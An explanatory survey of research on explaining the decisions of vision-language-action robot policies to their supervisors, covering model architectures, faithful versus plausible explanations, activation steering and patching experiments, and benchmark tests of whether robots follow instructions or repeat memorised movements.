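# Can the decisions of robots driven by foundation models be explained to the people who supervise them?

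## What controls these robots, and what would count as explaining a decision?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, such as text and images from the web, and then adapted to many tasks. An embodied foundation model controls or directs a robot. It receives camera images and an instruction, and its output becomes the movement of an arm, a humanoid or a vehicle. Researchers who try to explain these robots ask why a robot moved as it did, how anyone could check the answer, and whether the answer helps the people responsible for the robot. They draw on robotics, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and an older branch of engineering psychology that studies how people work alongside automation.

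*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that reaches for a black bowl it should put on a plate, but closes its gripper just short of the rim. Someone watching cannot tell whether the robot's policy, the learned rules that turn what it senses into its next action, misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close the gripper too early. The difference matters for the repair, because an engineer might check the camera mounting in the first case and the demonstrations that taught the policy its timing in the second.

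### From separate components to a single network

In a classical robot, the engineer could tell from the logs which component had failed. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how engineers design perception, state estimation, planning and control as distinct components with explicit interfaces. When a robot picks up a bowl, for example, the perception component outputs the bowl's coordinates. The planner uses them to choose a grasp and a path, which the controller turns into motor commands. If the logged coordinates are a few centimetres off, perception failed. If they are right but the plan closes the gripper before the arm arrives, planning failed.

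Some researchers still build robots this way, with newer components. The robot in *TiPToP* (2026) has a perception module that turns a camera image and the instruction into a three-dimensional scene with candidate grasps, a planner that searches for a feasible sequence of movements, and an execution module that follows it. Two failures in *FIT-MAC* (2026) show how separate steps help locate a fault. In one run, the instruction named the bowl next to a cookie box, but a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text and outputs text) picked the bowl next to a ramekin, so the controller grasped the wrong one. In another run, the model picked the right bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it. Because this robot chooses a target and grasps it in separate steps, the researchers could attribute the first failure to target selection and the second to grasping. This doesn't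 fully explain the first failure, because it is still unclear why the vision-language model picked the bowl next to the ramekin.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, removes most of these seams. It learns a direct mapping from images, instruction and joint readings to movements (*VoxelSBFL*, 2026). The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) says such a robot's competence lies in "frozen weights", whereas a classical robot has a program that an engineer can read. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), engineers investigating a failure can inspect a traditional robot's motion and control models because of how they are built, but with a VLA they have had little to examine except its behaviour.

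In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) point out that two leading VLAs have no dedicated module for grounding, the link between words or internal states and the objects and places they refer to. Any grounding emerges from training. No designer set aside a place in the network for the bowl's position, so nobody can simply look it up. The network may still compute something equivalent, but that has to be tested.

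### One decision, step by step

*$\pi_{0.5}$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that Physical Intelligence built for household robots with two arms, a wheeled base and four cameras. Suppose someone asks such a robot to clear a table, and the next item to clear is a bowl.

The network first cuts the camera images into patches and converts the patches, the words of the instruction and the readings of the robot's joints into lists of numbers called tokens. Its vision-language part processes these and writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the bowl". Movement comes afterwards. With $\mathbf{o}$ for the images and joint readings, $\ell$ for the instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ for the subtask and $\mathbf{a}$ for the movements, Black and colleagues write the policy as a product of two probabilities:

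$$\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a},\hat{\ell}\mid\mathbf{o},\ell)=\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{o},\hat{\ell})\;\pi_\theta(\hat{\ell}\mid\mathbf{o},\ell)$$

The original instruction shapes the subtask, and the subtask and images together shape the robot's movement. The instruction has no other effect on the movement.

A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the movements. In $\pi_{0.5}$ it has about 300 million parameters, beside roughly three billion in the vision-language part, and it draws on that larger part's internal states through attention, the operation by which one token takes in information from others. Its output is an action chunk: a short sequence of movements that the robot receives all at once. The method, flow matching, starts from random noise. During training the developers take a real chunk $A$ from a human demonstration, mix it with noise $\epsilon$ to get $\tau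 A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$, and train the expert to predict the direction from the noise to the real chunk, $A-\epsilon$. At run time the expert starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in ten small steps,

$$A^{\tau+\delta}=A^{\tau}+\delta\,v_\theta(A^{\tau},\mathbf{o}),\qquad \delta=0.1,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the predicted direction. After the tenth step the noise has become a chunk of target positions for the arms and gripper.

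To move the robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ sends targets 50 times a second to simple controllers that track them. Black and colleagues added no trajectory planner or collision detector in between, so a bad chunk reaches the motors unchecked, at least on these research robots.

Then the cameras supply new images and the cycle begins again. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives the timing for the model's predecessor, which computed movements in chunks of 50. Robots running at 50 movements a second carried out 25 of them, which took half a second, before the network computed a new chunk in 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. During that half second the robot ran open-loop, meaning that new images could not alter its movements.

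These details change what an explanation of the bowl failure has to cover. The natural unit of decision is the chunk, so the command to close may rest on an image about half a second old, and a third possible cause is that someone nudged the bowl in the meantime. The subtask is readable but too coarse to help, since "pick up the bowl" fits a misjudged position and an early closure equally well. The same policy can also output a different chunk from the same image if it starts from different noise, so a complete answer to "why did it close there?" may have to include the starting noise.

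Other VLAs vary the design. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the action module receives information from the vision-language part through separate cross-attention layers, and by default only every fourth of these layers takes in the words of the instruction. Google's RT-2 had no action expert and output movements as text tokens. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), a successor to $\pi_{0.5}$, keeps the separate action expert and enlarges it to 860 million parameters.

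Researchers test most of these policies in simulation, mainly on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks such as moving a bowl to a plate. Its four main suites contain 40 tasks in total and focus on spatial relations, objects, goals and longer sequences of steps. A rollout is one run of a policy on a task, and the success rate is the share of rollouts in which the policy completes the task. VLAs fine-tuned on LIBERO succeed in more than 90% of rollouts, as Grant and colleagues report, yet can fail when an object moves by a few centimetres. Policies can therefore have high success rates while producing their movements in very different ways.

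### Models that command skills

In the other kind of embodied foundation model, a general-purpose model looks at the scene, reasons in text and calls on skills or software tools to carry out its choices. It never outputs movements itself. *MAESTRO* (2025) gives such a model tools for segmenting images, measuring depth, proposing grasps and planning collision-free motion. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier examples such as SayCan, which chooses among learned skills by considering both their relevance to the instruction and their estimated value in the current state, and Code as Policies, which writes short programs that call perception and control functions.

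Such a system gives an observer more to read. *World Action Agent* (2026) reports a failure similar to the one with the bowl, in which a robot tried to grasp a pudding box. Before closing the gripper, the model stated that both fingers overlapped the sides of the box. The side camera showed the box offset from the fingers, and the gripper closed on nothing. The statement gives an observer a ready explanation, that the model misjudged the position, which they could not get from the VLA's chunk of numbers.

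The explanation may still be wrong. Guo and colleagues warn that readable intermediate text does not show that the robot relies on it when acting. The model might have called the grasping tool at that moment regardless of what it had written about the fingers. The two kinds of system also overlap. $\pi_{0.5}$ writes subtasks before it moves, other VLAs write whole reasoning chains, and a general-purpose model may command a skill that is itself a VLA. In that last case, the reasons for choosing the bowl and for closing the gripper can lie in different networks.

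### Three things that go by the name of transparency

People who ask for transparent robots may want different things. *AI RMF 1.0*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risks, distinguishes three. Transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why", in terms that mean something to the user.

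Transparency, as NIST uses the term, means disclosing information about a system, including its training data, the structure of its model, its intended uses, and who decided to deploy it and when. In the bowl example, the supervisor would get the policy's name and version, the conditions under which it was tested, and a log of when the gripper closed. A company could disclose all of this without knowing why the gripper closed.

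An account of the mechanism would identify which of the network's internal states represented the bowl, which ones made the gripper close, and how the first affected the second. It could be correct and still mean nothing to the person beside the arm. That person needs an explanation they can act on, perhaps that the policy underestimates the distance to a bowl when the lamp is behind it, so the lamp should be moved.

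The standard terms are easy to confuse. NIST calls an account of mechanism "explainability", but the researchers who produce such accounts call their field "mechanistic interpretability", and others use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. The terms "disclosure", "mechanism" and "usable explanation" are harder to confuse.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A usable explanation can be false, and its reader may have no way to tell. The standard terms for this problem come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. A network trained on human-written explanations will learn to write what people find convincing, regardless of what the policy computed.

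Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. People who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does better performance by users show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighting reflects nothing about how the classifier works.

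In the robot's case, a display might show a neat outline around the bowl on successful grasps and a ragged one before failures. An operator could use the ragged outline as an alarm, but would be wrong to conclude from it that the policy had misjudged the bowl's edges. A correct outline can also mislead. The training of $\pi_{0.5}$ included drawing boxes around relevant objects, so the model may be able to mark the bowl accurately on request, but that would not show that the action expert used the same location when it closed the gripper.

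Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so critics can nearly always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs. A method might explain a robot's grasps well and its placements badly, and an engineer could still use it for grasps. But somebody must decide how faithful is enough, and a safety engineer and a robot vendor may decide differently.

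### Changing a cause and watching the result

If reading an explanation cannot establish that it is faithful, the explanation has to be checked another way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which examines a technique for describing a model's internal states in words, requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. It cites an earlier result that some methods give the same explanation even after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers, which means the explanation cannot be about the model. To meet the requirement, researchers derive a prediction from the explanation, intervene on the model, and compare the result with the prediction.

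Observation alone often can't show what causes a robot's movement. Suppose an engineer finds a quantity in the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a given input, that rises just before every grasp. The quantity may cause the gripper to close, or it may be a by-product that the network computes from the image of a nearby bowl and never uses. If the quantity and the closure always occur together, more recordings will not separate these possibilities, but setting the quantity by hand can. The engineer holds it high while the arm is still far from the bowl. If the gripper closes, the quantity can cause closing. If the gripper stays open, the quantity is probably a by-product, although the network may also have a second way to produce the same movement.

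Researchers call this steering. Ahmed and colleagues steer along features, which are directions in the activations that each stand for one recognisable thing. They extract these features with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. As a control, they also steer along random directions of equal size, because any large disturbance might upset an arm. Wulff and Cangelosi use a related method called activation patching. They run the policy once with the correct instruction and once with a corrupted one, then repeat the corrupted run with the activation at one layer copied from the correct run. They score each output by its error against the demonstrated movement, and subtract the score of the unpatched corrupted run from that of the patched run. A large difference means that the movement depends on information carried by that layer.

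Each movement a robot makes changes the next image it receives, a complication that text models mostly lack. The effect of an intervention that shifts one chunk of actions may vanish as the policy corrects itself, or it may grow into a failure. Grant and colleagues therefore count an internal feature as a mechanism only if changing it has the predicted effect over a whole rollout. They also identify a limit of steering single features. In training, the bowl usually stood in the same place, so a feature that seems to represent the bowl may represent the place instead. Steering it moves the arm the same way in either case, and an intervention can support one explanation over another only if the two predict different results.

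In the gripper and bowl example, the rival explanations lead to different predictions. If the policy misjudged the position, correcting whatever internal state represents the position should delay the closure until the fingers reach the rim. If it decided to close too early, the same correction should change little, while suppressing the state that commands closing should keep the gripper open. Ahmed and colleagues built a failure monitor on a related distinction. The test may also support neither explanation, because "misjudged" and "decided" are words from robots with a perception module and a planner, and a VLA may compute position and timing together in a way that fits neither word.

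### Who supervises, and when trust is calibrated

A supervisor is any person responsible for the robot's conduct while it works, and the explanation each supervisor needs depends on what they can still do. A floor operator beside the arm has to predict its movements and stop it in time. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that help: motion is predictable if someone who knows the task can anticipate it, and legible if someone watching can infer the goal from it. The operator may understand the goal of the reach towards the bowl and still be surprised by the early closure. Because a policy like $\pi_0$ commits to half a second of movement in advance, a written explanation would reach this operator too late, though a warning light might come in time.

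Remote operators often rely on reports, rather than sight of the robot, to decide when to step in. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), 51 participants supervised an autonomous robotic system through status updates and interventions. In the study's models, trust was ambivalent towards performance for 59.2% of participants, pessimistic for 32.6% and optimistic for 8.2%, so one style of status report is unlikely to suit them all.

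The safety engineer arrives afterwards, has hours rather than the operator's few moments, and needs a diagnosis. An unfaithful explanation does the most direct damage here because it leads the engineer to fix the wrong thing. It also does harm when an employer, insurer or court wants to assign responsibility. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a judge who mistakes a convincing but false account of a model's prediction for its real reasoning. A household user lacks the training and tools to diagnose faults, and mostly wants to know whether to let the robot near fragile belongings.

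All of them must decide how far to rely on the machine. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust a robot without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to engage it. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, doubt that "trust" is the right word, since a robot can disappoint people but cannot betray them. Lee and See's definition works well enough for supervision because it allows a person's attitude to be compared with the machine's record.

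Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and an automated system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the capabilities, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. An explanation that calibrates trust must therefore sometimes lower it. A fluent, plausible account of every grasp could raise trust in bad grasps as well as good ones.

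Trust that is calibrated only on average is also not enough. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and functional specificity, which is how far that trust is tied to particular functions of the machine. An operator who knows that the arm picks up nine bowls in ten may trust it the right amount overall and still not know which attempts to watch.

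## Does the robot follow its instruction or repeat a learned movement?

Suppose someone asks a robot arm to put the alphabet soup in the basket, and the arm does it. The natural explanation is that the arm picked up the soup because someone asked for it. This implies that the arm would have moved differently without the request, or with a request for the tomato sauce. If it would have picked up the soup anyway, the explanation is false, even though it fits everything the person saw. More detailed explanations depend on this one being true. An engineer can't find the step in the network at which the word "soup" leads to a grasp if the word has no effect on the grasp.

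A high success rate does not show that a robot is following its instruction. Guo and colleagues point out that task success measures the whole system, so isolating the instruction's effect requires comparing runs that differ in the instruction. The usual LIBERO test does not make this comparison. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as its training tasks, and that only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy could therefore score close to 100% by repeating one memorised movement for each task.

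### Removing the instruction

Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction to five VLAs with an empty string and left the scene unchanged. The table shows success rates on three LIBERO suites, first with the correct instruction and then with the empty string.

| Policy | Objects suite | Goals suite | Spatial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% | 92% → 58% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% | 98% → 48% |
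| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% | not reported |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 91% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91% → 55% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | not reported | not reported |

OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with seven billion parameters and no separate action expert, hardly needs the instruction in the objects suite, because the scene usually shows which item the robot should pick up. In the goals suite, ten tasks share one scene, so the images cannot show which one the person wants. Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA succeed there close to 10% of the time, the rate expected of a policy that always carried out the same task. So the explanation "because you asked" is mostly false of OpenVLA-OFT in the objects suite but may well be true of it in the goals suite. A supervisor has to check the explanation for each kind of scene.

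Fei, Wang and colleagues (*LIBERO-Plus*, 2025) also ran OpenVLA-OFT with blank instructions. They too found little change in the objects suite, but report serious losses only in the suite of longer tasks, which does not fit the fall to 12% in the goals suite.

Success can also fall for a reason unrelated to meaning, because an empty string is an unusual input and may break the policy. SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, completed none of 500 runs in the objects suite with an empty instruction. It also failed all 12 runs with an irrelevant instruction, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the correct one. It depends entirely on having the right text, but these results don't show whether it uses the text to find the object.

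### Changing what the instruction says

A better test keeps the instruction readable but changes its meaning. Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of the task, and $\pi_{0.5}$ still carried it out in 29 of 30 runs. When the instruction named the wrong object, X-VLA completed the original task in 60% to 90% of runs in the objects suite. Fei and colleagues replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in scenes that contained both. The arm almost never completed the new task and tended to carry out the original one instead.

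Zhou and colleagues give examples in which neither the instruction nor the scene supported the robot arm's movement. When they asked for the salad dressing after replacing it with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they took the bottle away, the arm reached for its usual spot and closed on air. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". These are single examples without counts, so they show that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

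The network does carry information about the instruction. Grant and colleagues used activations in its late layers to identify which category of prompt a policy had received, with over 99% accuracy. But information can be present without affecting the movement, as with the engineer's quantity that rises before every grasp.

In the goals suite, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single direction to the activations at one early layer in the vision-language part of $\pi_{0.5}$. They computed this direction from the difference between activations under the real instruction and under the filler. With the edit, the policy completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 139 under the real instruction, 6 with a random direction of equal size, and 2 with a direction taken from another task. Comparable edits worked on four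 of the five VLAs, but not on OpenVLA-OFT. So when the scene leaves several goals open, the instruction can select one of them through an internal state that researchers can locate. The experiment did not test whether such an edit can override a competing instruction.

Wulff and Cangelosi examined smaller changes in wording. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten longer LIBERO tasks and corrupted the instructions in five ways:

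- They replaced a word with a synonym.
- They replaced a word with a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple".
- They reversed a direction, so that "the left plate" became "the right plate".
- They named an object that appears in no LIBERO scene.
- They deleted the instruction.

For each corruption they estimated how much every layer of the action module contributed to the change in the model's error. Direct activation patching is slow because it needs a separate run for every layer, so they mostly used an approximation called attribution patching:

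$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell)\approx(a_\ell^{\text{clean}}-a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})^{\top}\,\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}\mathcal{M}$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{M}$ is the error relative to the demonstrated movement. The formula multiplies the change in the activation by the error's sensitivity to that activation.

Both $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 reacted weakly when the instruction named an absent object, even though this made the task impossible. In GR00T, naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym. Empty instructions affected both models strongly, and reversed directions especially so. One possible reason is that the image is enough to identify a single mug, but doesn't show which of two plates is meant without the word "left". The empty-instruction results would fit this explanation.

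The evidence is firmer for GR00T than for $\pi_{0.5}$. When Wulff and Cangelosi patched selected layers directly, the results closely matched the approximation for GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but not for $\pi_{0.5}$ (0.09). For reversed directions in $\pi_{0.5}$, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

The study measures whether language influences the action, but Wulff and Cangelosi state that it cannot show whether the model interprets the language correctly. They compare every output with the original demonstration. If "left" becomes "right" and the error rises, the arm may be correctly heading for the right-hand plate, or it may be heading nowhere useful. They also score single predictions rather than running the robot to the end of a task, so a model can be sensitive to wording in their test and still finish the task from vision alone in Grant and colleagues' test.

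### Putting one task's activations into another

Suppose the robot has settled on a task. The network might represent it as "pick up the cup" and keep checking where the cup is, or as a path to a certain place on the table. Since steering a single feature may not separate the two, Grant and colleagues replaced whole layers of activations. They recorded a policy doing task A in scene A, then started it on task B in scene B and overwrote its activations at every time step $t$:

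$$h^{B}_{\ell}(t)\;\leftarrow\;h^{A}_{\ell}(t)\quad\text{for every layer }\ell\text{ in }S$$

Here $h_{\ell}(t)$ is the activations at layer $\ell$, and $S$ is the set of overwritten layers. In $\pi_{0.5}$, these were layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, overwritten at all 50 positions of the action chunk. The arm should adapt to scene B if the activations represent a task to carry out on whatever is in view, but move as it did in scene A if they represent a path.

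To score a run, Grant and colleagues compared the direction of the resulting movements $\mathbf{a}_t$ with those of ordinary runs of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(\mathbf{a}_t,\mathbf{a}_t^A)-\cos(\mathbf{a}_t,\mathbf{a}_t^B)$$

A positive $\Delta_t$ means that the movement resembles task A more than task B. Grant and colleagues excluded near-ties, where $\Delta_t$ was within 0.05 of zero. On this measure, $\pi_{0.5}$ followed the path of the injected task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, compared with 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the task it was actually instructed to do in 2.6% of episodes. Injecting a random direction of equal size into $\pi_{0.5}$ gave about 50%, the rate expected by chance, so the result depends on what the activations contain. Comparing directions is a lenient test of whether two paths match. When they compared the shapes of whole paths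 in a smaller set of 338 episodes, 87% were closer to the injected task.

The 99.6% is less damning than it sounds. The action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two, and overwriting them at every position leaves the policy almost nothing to compute afterwards. Grant and colleagues observe that if the starting noise matches too, the output is identical to the recorded action. An arm whose final activations come from task A will perform task A, much as a classical robot would if someone replaced its motor commands. The experiment establishes that these last layers hold a finished path with no later check against the camera image, but it provides much less evidence about whether $\pi_{0.5}$ looks for the object when it computes that path without intervention.

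The lower rates also need careful interpretation. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, in which layers of the action expert repeatedly draw on the vision-language part. But they could replace only one component of each layer's output in SmolVLA, which may also explain part of the difference. GR00T's rate falls from 57.0% to 6.7% on a measure that uses the gripper's velocity and includes near-ties.

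In SmolVLA, the two parts of the network did respond differently. Injection into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injection into the vision-language part mostly left it stalled. Grant and colleagues propose diagnosing failures by this difference. A definite reach to the wrong spot suggests a fault in the action expert, and an arm that never makes a definite reach suggests a fault in the vision-language part. A safety engineer could apply this rule using only video. But the rule is based on faults the researchers created, and faults in ordinary use may look different.

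### The same experiment on a real arm

Grant and colleagues then fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ for a UR10e, an industrial arm, on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The arm succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary runs. They tested injection on two of the tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When they injected block-stacking activations but gave the toy instruction, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs. When they injected toy-task activations but gave the block-stacking instruction, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. The arm never switched tasks in 49 runs without injection, and it switched once in 48 runs with a random direction injected.

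Next, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs with injected activations, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper there and released. It picked up nothing if the spot was empty, and the wrong block if another block was there. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

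Without the injected activations, the same policy reached the object in its new place. So this robot does use its cameras to locate things, and the fixed path comes from the activations that the researchers inserted. "It found the toy and went to it" is a fair description of the ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues did not shift a whole scene, so the displaced-object test doesn't show whether the recorded path is fixed relative to the workspace or to some landmark in the scene.

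### When the scene differs from training

In simulation, policies miss moved objects without any injection. Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO by altering the standard tasks in five ways: changing the look or size of objects, moving objects, rewording instructions, asking for a different task in the same scene, and changing the background. All the altered tasks could still be completed. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, which had scored above 90% on the standard tasks, scored zero when objects were moved. The best result for $\pi_{0.5}$ under the same change was 38%, in the goals suite. Policies did better with new colours and reworded instructions, but Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy repeating a memorised movement would also pass those tests.

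They conclude that the policies memorise movements and do not perceive the scene. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. The demonstrations in LIBERO hardly vary an object's position, so a policy that learns "go to the bowl" and one that learns "go to this spot" make the same predictions in training, and training does not favour the first. People who set up a real table by hand rarely put things back in exactly the same place, which may be why the UR10e could handle a displaced object.

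Engineers call a difference between the conditions of training and those of use a distribution shift. LIBERO-Plus measures how several kinds of shift affect success, using 10,030 altered tasks in its final form. Fei and colleagues varied the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the images. They first tested ten policies on each change separately, with these results for three of them:

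| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

A person might overlook the most harmful changes. An operator would notice a dark room, but perhaps not that someone had knocked the camera bracket or parked the arm in an unusual pose. The layout figures also combine two effects. Adding objects to the table did little harm to several policies, including $\pi_0$, while moving the target object did a lot.

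A camera on the arm's wrist partly protects a policy against losing its usual view from the main camera. The success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera fell to 16.8% when the main camera moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in roughly 43% to 67% of runs, but success fell almost to zero when every camera was blacked out. These policies depend on vision, so any movements they have memorised still need images to trigger and guide them.

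Changes can also do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If the changes did harm independently, $s_{11}s_{00}$ would equal $s_{10}s_{01}$. For instance, a policy that always succeeds with no change, but succeeds 60% of the time under one change and 50% under another, would succeed 30% of the time under both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each, and found that success under both was consistently lower than this equation predicts. An engineer who tests one change at a time will therefore overestimate how well the robot performs at a site where several things differ at once.

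Distribution shift can be a useful explanation of failure for a supervisor. If the camera has moved since training, for example, someone can check its position and correct it. The claim that moving the camera causes failures has experimental support, because the success rate fell when researchers moved it. Distribution shift explains failure rates better than single failures, since OpenVLA-OFT also fails occasionally with the camera in place. It also doesn't explain what went wrong inside the network.

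Small differences in the starting layout can affect whether the robot succeeds. On one long LIBERO task, Grant and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ failed on 25 consecutive starting layouts, but succeeded on 23 and 20 layouts in the neighbouring groups of 25. An operator who saw only layouts where the robot succeeded would have no reason to expect it to fail.

### Does larger or more varied training solve the problem?

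These may be the faults of young, narrowly trained models, and scores have risen quickly. A policy tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeds in 96.75% of runs on LIBERO and, with no further training, in 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. It still does worst when the arm's starting pose (60.77%) or the camera's viewpoint (65.67%) changes. CogACT2, a VLA developed at Microsoft Research Asia (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), reaches 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus.

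Changes in the hardware setup still lower success rates. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a different camera position lowers the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the spatial suite from 98.4% to 75.2%. Another policy, LingBot-VA, drops from 95.0% to 36.4% on the longer tasks.

Model size does not explain the progress. CogACT2 has 2.4 billion parameters, about a third as many as OpenVLA, which scored 15.6% on LIBERO-Plus. More data of the same kind may not help much either. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations from the goals suite, and the injected task took over in all 54 runs at each size. That test is weak, because overwriting the last layers would probably redirect the arm however many demonstrations the model was trained on. But the ordinary success rate also stayed at 97% to 98%, so a tenfold increase in data can leave a standard score almost unchanged.

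The evidence for varied training is much stronger. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under altered conditions. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With camera changes it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with changes in the arm's starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Because the gains differed so much between types of change, a supervisor who is told only that a policy had "diverse" training can't tell which changes it can handle.

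Liang and colleagues used far more varied training data. They pretrained CogACT2 on about 2.5 million robot episodes, along with recordings of human hands and movement targets derived from still images. A single image can supply several targets, each with its own instruction. This removes the shortcut in LIBERO, because the scene alone no longer predicts the movement.

Liang and colleagues also strengthened the influence of language directly. During training they sometimes left out the instruction, so that the model learned to predict movements both with and without it. When the robot runs, a technique called classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the two predictions, which gives the instruction more effect on the movement. They report that this consistently improved success and generalisation. However, a misread instruction would also have more effect.

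High scores on LIBERO-Plus don't show whether a robot is following its instruction or repeating a learned movement. The benchmark's language changes reword the request without asking for anything different, so a policy that matched movements to scenes could pass many of them. LIBERO-PRO is a better test because it includes new tasks in familiar scenes. The model in *Beyond Which* (2026) succeeds in 98.9% of runs on LIBERO and 88.2% on LIBERO-Plus, but only 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO. The ICML paper *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* reports similar weaknesses in high-scoring models, which fail to react when the meaning of an instruction changes and fail when the surroundings change in trivial ways.

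An average score on LIBERO-PRO can hide a failure to follow instructions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, compare $\pi_{0.5}$ with a general-purpose model that looks at camera images, reasons in text and then writes the gripper's next position. They trained this model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing simulated tasks, and gave it no demonstrations to copy. The two models' average scores over four kinds of change are fairly close, at 53.3% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 62.1% for the reasoning model. But when the instruction asks for a new task in a familiar scene, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds in 0.75% of episodes and the reasoning model in 57.4%.

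When the request changes, the reasoning model often makes a different and correct movement. On the familiar tasks of ordinary LIBERO, it is less dependable than fine-tuned VLAs, scoring 74.4% where they exceed 90%. GPT-6 Astra, controlling the simulated arm in the same way, reached 80.6% at its highest reasoning setting and 49.3% at its medium setting. Tang and colleagues suspect that reasoning in text is particularly important for generalisation. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the reasoning model is also larger than $\pi_{0.5}$, with 27 billion parameters to roughly three billion, and was trained by trial and error rather than imitation.

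## What can engineers read inside the network?

Behavioural tests show whether changing the instruction or the scene changes a robot's movement, but not how the network arrived at the movement. An engineer with the network's weights can record its activations while the robot works, and look there for the reason a gripper closed short of a bowl. The available methods support claims of different strength. A linear probe shows that the activations contain some information, and masking parts of the camera image shows which parts the movement depends on. A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active at a given moment. To find out whether the policy acts through one of those features, the engineer has to steer the feature by changing its activation and check whether the movement changes.

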